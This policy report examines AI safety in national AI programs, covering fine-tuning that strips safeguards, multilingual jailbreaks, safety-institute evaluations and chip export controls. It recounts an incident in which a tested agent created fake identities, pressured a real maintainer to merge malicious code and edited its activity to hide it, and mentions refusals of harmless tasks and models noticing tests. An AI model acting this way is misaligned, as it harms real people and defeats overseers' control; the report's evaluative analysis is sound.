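A model usually learns to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, from a relatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters, so if the new examples only reward helpful answers, the model may start to refuse less often, even if nobody intended it. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can do so very cheaply. In 2023, researchers stripped most of them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

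Research has found that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect was weaker in open-weight models.

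A national developer is unlikely to train on deliberately bad code, but the result means that a government that adapts a foreign model for its tax office can't assume the original safety tests still apply. It needs to test the adapted model again, including on subjects that weren't in the new data.

Developers that train from scratch can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well on other subjects as unfiltered ones, and they still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The method doesn't help if a user can find the information elsewhere and put it in the prompt.

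The models in that experiment were smaller than many national ones, so Sarvam or the Apertus team could afford to do the same. Training a national model from scratch could be safer in this respect than adapting Llama, because it is harder to teach a model knowledge it lacks than to remove its habit of refusing.

### Safeguards in languages other than English

Companies do much of their safety training in English, and it doesn't always carry over to other languages. In a 2023 experiment, researchers translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got GPT-4 to comply with 79 percent of them, compared with almost none in English. More recent research, including joint tests by national safety institutes, still tends to find a gap, although it is usually smaller for widely spoken languages.

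National models face two safety problems at once when a developer fine-tunes a foreign model and offers it in a language that the original safety training barely covered. If the developer relies on English tests, it can miss the failures that its users are most likely to see. Kim Myung-joo said in an interview that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean.

National developers are well placed to write safety tests for their own countries because they know the language and the local risks. The Korean telecoms company KT has published a test with 14,135 examples, including some on Korean rental fraud and the territorial dispute over Dokdo (The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*). A safety test translated from English would probably not cover these topics.

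LG's results suggest that model safety in Korean can improve quickly. According to the benchmark site Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, LG's K-EXAONE model scored 96.1 out of 100 on a Korean safety test in January 2026, compared with 58 for an earlier, smaller LG model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73 and an Alibaba model 66.2. But this is an in-house test, and a company can train for a test it knows. A similar gap in independent tests would be good evidence that a sovereign AI program had raised standards for Korean speakers.

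### Which risks are smaller because the models are behind

A common reply to these concerns is that the models are too weak to add much danger. All the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, according to CNAS, and a fine-tuned model is rarely much more capable than its base.

A poorly protected national model adds little to the risk of the most extreme kinds of misuse. Somebody who wants help making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid will look for the most capable model available, and can already download stronger Chinese models for free. Such a national model also does little to speed up the race among frontier developers.

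Specialised models are a partial exception. A general model years behind the frontier could still become dangerous if a government trained it on restricted data about weapons or software vulnerabilities. CNAS lists a French defence AI program and a Ukrainian defence data platform among the sovereign projects, and SK Telecom's model is meant for defence as well as manufacturing, law and tax. A security agency should worry more about who can get such a model's weights than about its rank on a general benchmark.

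Less advanced models can still cause everyday harms, such as giving bad medical advice, helping with fraud or answering a tax question wrongly. These harms depend mainly on how many people use a model and what it is allowed to do, and weaker models may make more mistakes. Government backing can also bring a model more users than its quality alone would attract. In Switzerland, the canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents. This was a sensible choice because it translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, but a flaw in it could expose information about people who never chose to use it.

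AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, extend this problem. Kim Myung-joo warned that an agent acting for one person can harm someone who doesn't use AI. He wants people to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. That precaution is as necessary for a mediocre national model as for the best American one.

In 2027 South Korea will start a separate frontier AI project with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment, which companies have to match. The government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Those two items account for all the public money, so any safety testing would have to be funded from those budgets or with private money.

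In 안's interview, Ryu said Korea couldn't realistically compete on equal terms with the richest American companies but could aim to come close to China's best open models. He didn't present Japan, France or the Emirates as the competitors to beat, so the pressure on this project comes mostly from the United States and China.

If the project goes ahead, Korea could reach the 10^26 operations that separate middle powers from countries with a frontier developer. Over 100 days, 10,000 chips would each need to average

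10^26 / (10,000 × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second.

That is about half the B200's peak speed, and Vera Rubin chips are considerably faster. A Korean company would then have crossed the AI Basic Act's computing threshold for the first time. If its model also met the Act's other two tests, the Ministry of Science and ICT would have to enforce safety duties against a project it had set up and funded.

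## National safety institutes as extra evaluators

If a Korean company trains a frontier model with public money, someone outside the company and the ministry funding it should test the model. South Korea and many other middle powers have national safety institutes for this. The international network of these institutes includes the United States and nine middle powers (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom).

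New safety institutes are one of the more plausible ways for national AI programs to raise safety standards. A government that builds its own models often wants its own experts, and more experts might find more flaws. But this only works if the institutes have real access to the models and don't all run the same tests.

### How an institute tests a model

An institute can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. It needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release or with its filters switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has voluntary arrangements with American developers for this kind of access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it can disable cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, because it is a "trusted testing partner". By testing a model with and without the filters, an institute can measure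 how hard they are to get past and what the model could do for someone who succeeded.

To measure dangerous capabilities, evaluators give a model a task, some tools and several attempts. AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to break into. Evaluators also decide how many tokens the model can use per attempt, and a small budget can make a model look weaker than it is. In a 2025 joint test by the network, doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no improvement. But AISI found that bigger budgets did raise the success rates of newer models, so an institute that kept the old limit would have underestimated those models.

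Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, because a score can be too high or too low. AISI found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents in the 2025 test ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. Their success rates might have been higher without those faults.

Evaluators test safeguards by leaving the filters on and trying to get round them. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that works for many different harmful requests. AISI also tests whether models follow their developers' intentions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab to see whether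 the models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research.

The institute then reports to the developer and may publish some of its findings. Canada's institute recommends publishing the purpose and methods of an evaluation but withholding details that would help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks. The developer decides whether to fix the problem, and the institute can repeat the attack to test the fix.

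### The institutes compared

Staff and budget figures for 2026 are scarce, and the amounts governments have announced cover different periods. Britain began with £100 million in 2023, and its institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Canada promised C$50 million over five years in 2024, and Australia committed A$29.9 million in 2025. India's institute is a network of universities and other research bodies under the IndiaAI Mission. France's institute coordinates existing state bodies, so its budget is hard to separate from theirs.

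The institutes' published work is a better guide to what they can do. The table lists their roles in the network's three joint tests up to July 2025 and examples of their other work up to late 2026.

| Institute | Role in the joint tests | Other published work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Helped lead all three and ran models | Research on more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025 |
| Singapore | Helped lead all three and ran models | Guide to testing whole AI systems, not just models |
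| Japan | Helped lead one and ran its own tests in Japanese | Hosts the report on that test |
| South Korea | Ran extra tests on AI agents | Tests of 42 models, none before release |
| France | Ran extra tests on AI agents | Paper on priorities for evaluators with few resources |
| Australia | Ran models in two | Agreement with Britain to share research |
| Canada | Translated and analysed, with no documented model runs | Paper on what evaluators should disclose |
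| India | Not a member of the network | No comparable model tests found |

Australia had evaluators before it had a safety institute. It took part in a joint test published in February 2025, nine months before the government announced funding for the institute. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency. Counting new institutes therefore exaggerates how much new expertise governments have created.

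The institutes probably differ most in whether they can test models before release. Britain and the United States jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, and AISI later tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Korea's institute has tested only released models. Test results that arrive after release can still be used to warn users and improve the next version, but they can't inform the decision to release.

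### What the British institute found

AISI's clearest finding is that AI models are getting better at hacking very quickly. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second about 5.9 times.

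In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences.

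AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

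The institute says these results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the hacking ability of both models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach that level by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy test is good but incomplete evidence of that ability, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

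OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out the Critical level. AISI confirmed the danger OpenAI had identified, so the public no longer has to rely on the company's word. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Such warnings can improve safety even if the developer changes nothing.

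In July 2026, AISI reported that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Many national developers start from open-weight models, so the argument that their products are too weak to be dangerous holds for less time after each advance at the frontier.

### Three joint tests

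The network has published three joint testing exercises. They were mainly experiments in how to test, so their scores are weak evidence about whether the latest models are safe.

In the pilot, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes separately tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used the same public sets of questions but wrote their own code and instructions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results, in percent:

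| Test | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

The teams compared code and transcripts and found that Singapore's first mathematics score was too low because of how its test extracted answers and limited their length. The reading scores differed because the institutes gave the model different instructions. The American institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, which raised the American score to more than nine points above Britain's.

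The next exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards.

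On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Answers in English were slightly better overall than those in the other languages, but worse on privacy. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to jailbreaks only about 50 percent of the time. These figures come from a single run per language, and few people checked each translation or answer.

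Human annotators disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15 percent of Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model being tested mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted the answer, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user.

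In July 2025 the network published tests of AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models handled 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The network added Hindi to the test languages and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

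Average pass rates were about 46 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other. The failures include both dangerous behaviour and cases where an agent refused a harmless request or couldn't complete it. Failures of the second kind were common, affecting about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English. The pass rates also depend on few tasks, so a difference of two percentage points between languages amounts to only about three tasks.

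The annotators disagreed about what counts as harm. They debated whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. In unclear cases, some annotators chose pass or fail where others recorded "not applicable". The two AI graders disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks on average, even more often than in the language tests.

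Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also tested two other models on hacking tasks. They varied the models' temperature, a setting that makes answers more or less random. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt the performance of "Model E" but not "Model F". AISI's shorter account swaps the two models. This minor slip shows why someone other than a report's writers should check it.

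### Do more institutes find more flaws?

If an evaluator has a 40 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, three evaluators working independently have a

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 ≈ 0.78

chance that at least one will find it. If they all use the same tools, with the same access and the same blind spots, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 40 percent.

More realistic cases lie between these extremes. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 70 percent chance that any one evaluator finds each one, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. The average is still 40 percent, but three independent evaluators would together find 97 percent of the easy flaws and only 27 percent of the hard ones.

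| How three evaluators work | Chance that at least one finds a flaw |
|---|---|
| Independently, with all flaws equally hard to find | 78% |
| Independently, with half the flaws easy and half hard | 62% |
| Independently half the time, and with shared blind spots the other half | 59% |
| With the same blind spots every time | 40% |

The later exercises belong nearer the bottom of the table because of how the institutes divided the work. In the language tests, Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of the runs, in one language each. The others mostly studied the answers that Singapore sent them. If Singapore had made another mistake like its early one in mathematics, most of the other institutes would have graded faulty output without being able to rerun the test.

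Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found the same division of work throughout the network. They coded what each of the ten member institutes did in each of the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya and Canada had no documented model runs in any exercise. Canada is rich, so poverty alone cannot explain this. The public records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

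The institutes also share software. Korea AISI lists Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as the network's testing tools, and the hacking tests used an American version of a public benchmark. A fault in any of these could mislead several institutes at once.

Language is the big exception. Suppose a flaw appears only in Korean. Three institutes that test in English will never find it, however independent they are, while one that tests in Korean might have a 40 percent chance of finding it. Disagreements between people and AI graders suggest this matters in practice, since an institute that trusted the grader would have misjudged nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers. A new institute therefore adds most if it covers a language or local risk that nobody else tests. An Indian institute would be especially useful, since the network tested models in Telugu and Hindi without one.

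The pilot also showed the value of independent work, because Singapore might not have noticed its error if Britain and the United States had not run the same test with their own code. However, the error was in a test rather than in the model.

Different evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges Irregular rated "Hard" but none of those it rated "Elite". In AISI's tests, the same model compromised the Zero Energy network in every completed run. Both results can be right because the targets were different, but someone who had read only Irregular's report might have underestimated the model.

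Nobody has measured whether three institutes find more flaws than one. In their joint exercises, the institutes did not plant known flaws in a model and record who found them. AISI has used a similar design, an "auditing game", to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. If the network gave several institutes the same model with hidden flaws, it could measure how often they miss the same ones.

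NAAIMES's current priority is to make evaluations more alike. Its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), includes advice on choosing tests and keeping logs. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance should make results easier to compare. It probably will, and it can help new institutes avoid beginners' mistakes. But institutes that all use the same tests will miss the same flaws. They would do better to agree on how to record and report tests while deliberately looking for different flaws.

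### The test that attacked a real project

Having more evaluators also creates more places where a test can go wrong. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to add malicious code to a real, public software project on GitHub.

AISI had given the agent a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access to download tools. The agent looked for another way to solve the challenge. It researched the public project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When people publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

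AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Its investigators then checked all 122 runs of the challenge, which involved seven models. In ten runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. One agent also left public messages that helped later agents reuse its accounts, so the runs influenced each other.

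The test set-up contributed to this misbehaviour. Some prompts misled the agent into treating the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, although it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told it to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring its actions as they happened. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters, so the tested system differed from the one ordinary customers used.

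AISI says it can't be sure when the agent had identified its targets as real. In an October follow-up, it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour may have improved or they may just have recognised the test.

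AISI is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, and it planned an outside review by METR. The accident also led it to test whether other models would do the same. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The incident is still a warning for governments that plan new institutes. If each institute had a 5 percent chance per year of a serious accident, ten of them would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one. Adding evaluators raises the chance of an accident in the same way that it raises the chance of finding flaws. AISI is among the most experienced institutes, yet general security monitoring caught the problem only after the agent had contacted real people. A new institute with a small security team could take longer to notice.

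### What developers changed after a test

The best examples of developers fixing problems come from voluntary work with the British and American institutes. In September 2025, OpenAI said the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. Together, they would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had also received more than a dozen reports from the British institute about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and had changed some of its software and filters in response.

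Anthropic similarly reported that month that the two institutes had found several ways past its safeguards, including hiding harmful requests in coded text. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign part of its protection rather than block that single attack.

These examples are convincing because the companies described specific flaws and what they did about them. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and we don't know how many findings they ignored. Comparable examples involving the smaller institutes are hard to find.

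More often, a developer improves its safeguards without saying whether an institute's test was the reason. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training methods and its own investment. AISI's attacks may have helped, but OpenAI's own testers and fear of bad publicity could have led to the same work.

### Dropping the word "safety"

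Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to its members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

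American politics is a more likely reason for dropping the word "safety" than rivalry between middle powers, since several of them kept it. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada still have safety institutes, and Australia announced a new one less than a month before the network changed its name.

Work on severe risks continued after the name changes. AISI has since run its hardest hacking tests and discovered the GitHub attack. The loss is clearer for harms such as discrimination, which Britain explicitly removed from its institute's mission.

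The network's emphasis on measurement leaves out what result should delay a model's release. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages, but none of them specifies such a result. The members also hadn't agreed on whether an evaluation must explain how the thing it measures could lead to real harm.

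### Institutes without the power to act

Outside the EU, a developer can usually ignore a bad evaluation result. According to Schwab and colleagues, governments in their sample mostly built capacity to observe models instead of placing duties on their developers. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can investigate and order fixes. Britain's proposed inspection powers could give it some of the same authority.

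A weak institute may still be a useful first step toward regulation. To write sensible rules, legislators need help from people who understand the models, and a regulator without competent testers would have to accept the developers' claims. But the Medicare breach did more than Australia's institute to prompt the country's planned duties, and Britain has had an institute for three years without passing the law it promised.

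Competition for investment may help explain why governments tend to set up safety institutes before they impose duties on developers. An institute that tests models by agreement places very little burden on developers, so a government can create one without worrying that investors will leave. It also gives ministers something to announce at summits. If so, competition could increase governments' capacity to evaluate models while discouraging them from taking the power to act on the results. This is only an inference, because a government with no rivals might also start with the cheaper and less controversial step.

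Depending on a company's consent can also make an institute less willing to publish bad news. Adan and colleagues cite an argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. AISI's detailed account of how Anthropic's model behaved suggests that a strong institute can resist this pressure, but a smaller one that has just gained access to its first unreleased model would have more to lose.

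An institute's access to American models depends on the US government as well as the developer. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it can interrupt that access.

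## Export controls and conditional access to chips and models

A government that can interrupt access to AI can also attach conditions to it. The United States sets such conditions mainly through export controls, rules under which a state licenses or forbids the sale of a technology abroad. Many sovereign AI programs run on American chips, so Washington could require the buyers to test their models, and middle powers competing for the same chips would have a reason to agree. So far, Washington has mostly used its conditions to keep chips away from China.

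### How a condition can raise a standard

The supplier needs something that buyers can't easily get elsewhere, a clear requirement, a way to check whether buyers meet it, and a credible threat to stop supplying those that don't.

Suppose access is worth V to a buyer, its best alternative is worth A, and meeting the requirement costs C. A buyer that cheats saves C, but with probability p the supplier notices and cuts it off, which leaves it with the alternative. There is also a probability q that the supplier cuts off everyone, including buyers that comply. Complying is worthwhile if

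C ≤ (1 − q) × p × (V − A).

With V = 100, this gives:

| Situation | A | p | q | Most a buyer would pay to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alternative, decent checks, reliable supply | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Checks catch only one cheat in ten | 40 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| Supplier cuts everyone off one time in five | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 24 |
| The same, with a better alternative | 80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |

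Unreliable supply by itself only lowers the figure from 30 to 24, but it also gives buyers a reason to improve their alternative. Raising A from 40 to 80 is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 to a complying buyer if q is 0.2, but only 0.8 if q is 0.02. Once the buyer has the better alternative, it will give up very little to satisfy the supplier.

All four steps can fail in practice. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already made chips less of a chokepoint. Similarly, when the United States limited exports of armed drones, buyers turned to China and Turkey. A supplier can also ask for the wrong safeguards, since a company that guards its chips perfectly could still train a dangerous model on them.

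Checking compliance is the weakest step. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses the chips after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but they do not provide these abilities. The United States has tried to write tougher checks for sales to China itself. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment and requires applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places. The laboratory confirms the chips' capabilities, but not how customers will use them.

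The threat can also be weak. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that on 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, a requirement since November 2023. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, infers in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms may have made such sales for over a year. The department's guidance also let companies keep using the chips they already had. If FDD is right, those buyers faced almost no penalty.

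### The chip quotas of January 2025

The most ambitious attempt to attach conditions to chips was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its final days. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it gave eighteen close allies preferential access, shut out countries under an American arms embargo almost completely and set quotas for everyone else. India, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states were all subject to quotas.

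Each country in that group had a quota of 790 million units of processing performance through 2027. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the quota was equal to

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

A company could buy far more chips if it was approved as a "validated end user", which required meeting American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and reporting. Each approved company from the middle group could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the quota shared by all unapproved buyers in a country. A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with the United States.

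These strong incentives never took effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and some of the baseline security duties for approved buyers would have started only in January 2026, according to JD Supra. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it (WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025)). It promised a replacement, but for the next eighteen months it dealt with countries and companies mostly one at a time. We therefore cannot learn from the quotas whether buyers would have improved their security to get more chips.

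The framework contained little about the safety of models. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted open-weight models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note. Protecting weights from theft matters for safety because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. But the framework didn't require buyers to test their own models for dangerous capabilities.

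Such a rule would have a precedent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the United States has had approved buyers since 2007, when it let selected companies in China receive certain sensitive goods without individual licences if they accepted monitoring and limits on use. The paper proposes extending this approach to safety conditions, which no government has yet tried with AI chips.

### What G42 changed to get chips

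The Gulf deals are much better evidence, because the main buyer changed its behaviour before it got what it wanted. The United States has required licences for advanced chips in most Gulf states since 2023. According to Mondaq, it kept this requirement when it dropped the quotas, although it exempted India and Malaysia.

G42, the Abu Dhabi company, had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned stakes in Chinese technology firms. In late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. By early 2024 its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, under a security agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

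The chips followed slowly. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also cites an assurance framework that G42 announced in February 2026 to secure American AI infrastructure across Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on technology supply chains.

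All four steps worked reasonably well here. Nvidia's chips were much better than Huawei's, the requirement was clear, Washington could see whether G42 had sold its shares and replaced its equipment, and G42 knew it would not get the chips unless it complied. But the Emirates also had influence over Washington. Chatham House describes the country as a valued partner that used its money, energy and location to win concessions.

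Competition between the Emirates and Saudi Arabia may have helped Washington get its terms. Both want to be the region's AI hub, and if one had refused, only the other would have got the chips. But neither had a comparable alternative supplier, so Washington could probably have got similar terms from either one alone.

The known conditions are almost entirely about China, security and reporting. Microsoft and G42 also promised to develop AI responsibly, and American scrutiny could be one reason G42 published its safety framework. But G42 had already promised the framework at the Seoul summit, along with many other companies, and the safeguards on its K2 Think model still failed quickly. The chip deals changed whom G42 does business with, but there is little sign that they affected how it tests models.

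### Malaysia's permits and the rule on remote use

Malaysia changed its law under similar pressure. American officials suspected smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and were considering new restrictions on the country. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country needs a permit and must give at least 30 days' notice.

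Malaysia's permit requirement for chip exports is a clear case of a middle power tightening binding law to protect its chip supply. But the requirement doesn't address model safety, and it applies only to chips that leave the country, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre.

A US rule restricting remote use of advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion.

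The rule sets a common minimum standard for countries that compete for data centres. Johor and Bangkok can no longer compete for Chinese customers by vetting them less strictly, at least with American chips. An outside constraint like this can stop a race to the bottom, but this one covers who uses the chips. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and doesn't mention testing models (BIS, 2026).

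The rule could also discourage compliance, because Malaysia introduced its permits in 2025 and still came under the new licence requirement sixteen months later. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting by the exporter. A Malaysian company building a national data centre therefore needs a licence that an American cloud company in the same country may not need. Strong security could help the Malaysian company get the licence, but it cannot qualify the company for the exemption.

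### The cut-off of June 2026

A supplier can cut off access to models much faster than to chips, because it can switch off a service overnight, while a buyer keeps the chips it already has. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and issued its order on 12 June.

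Anthropic says weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's case is hard to judge because, according to Tech Policy Press, the letter was not public and its reasons were known mostly second-hand. One single-source report gave a different motive, fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

The order was also a new use of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Until June, foreign customers had little reason to expect that export controls could apply to a chatbot running in an American data centre. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

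The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

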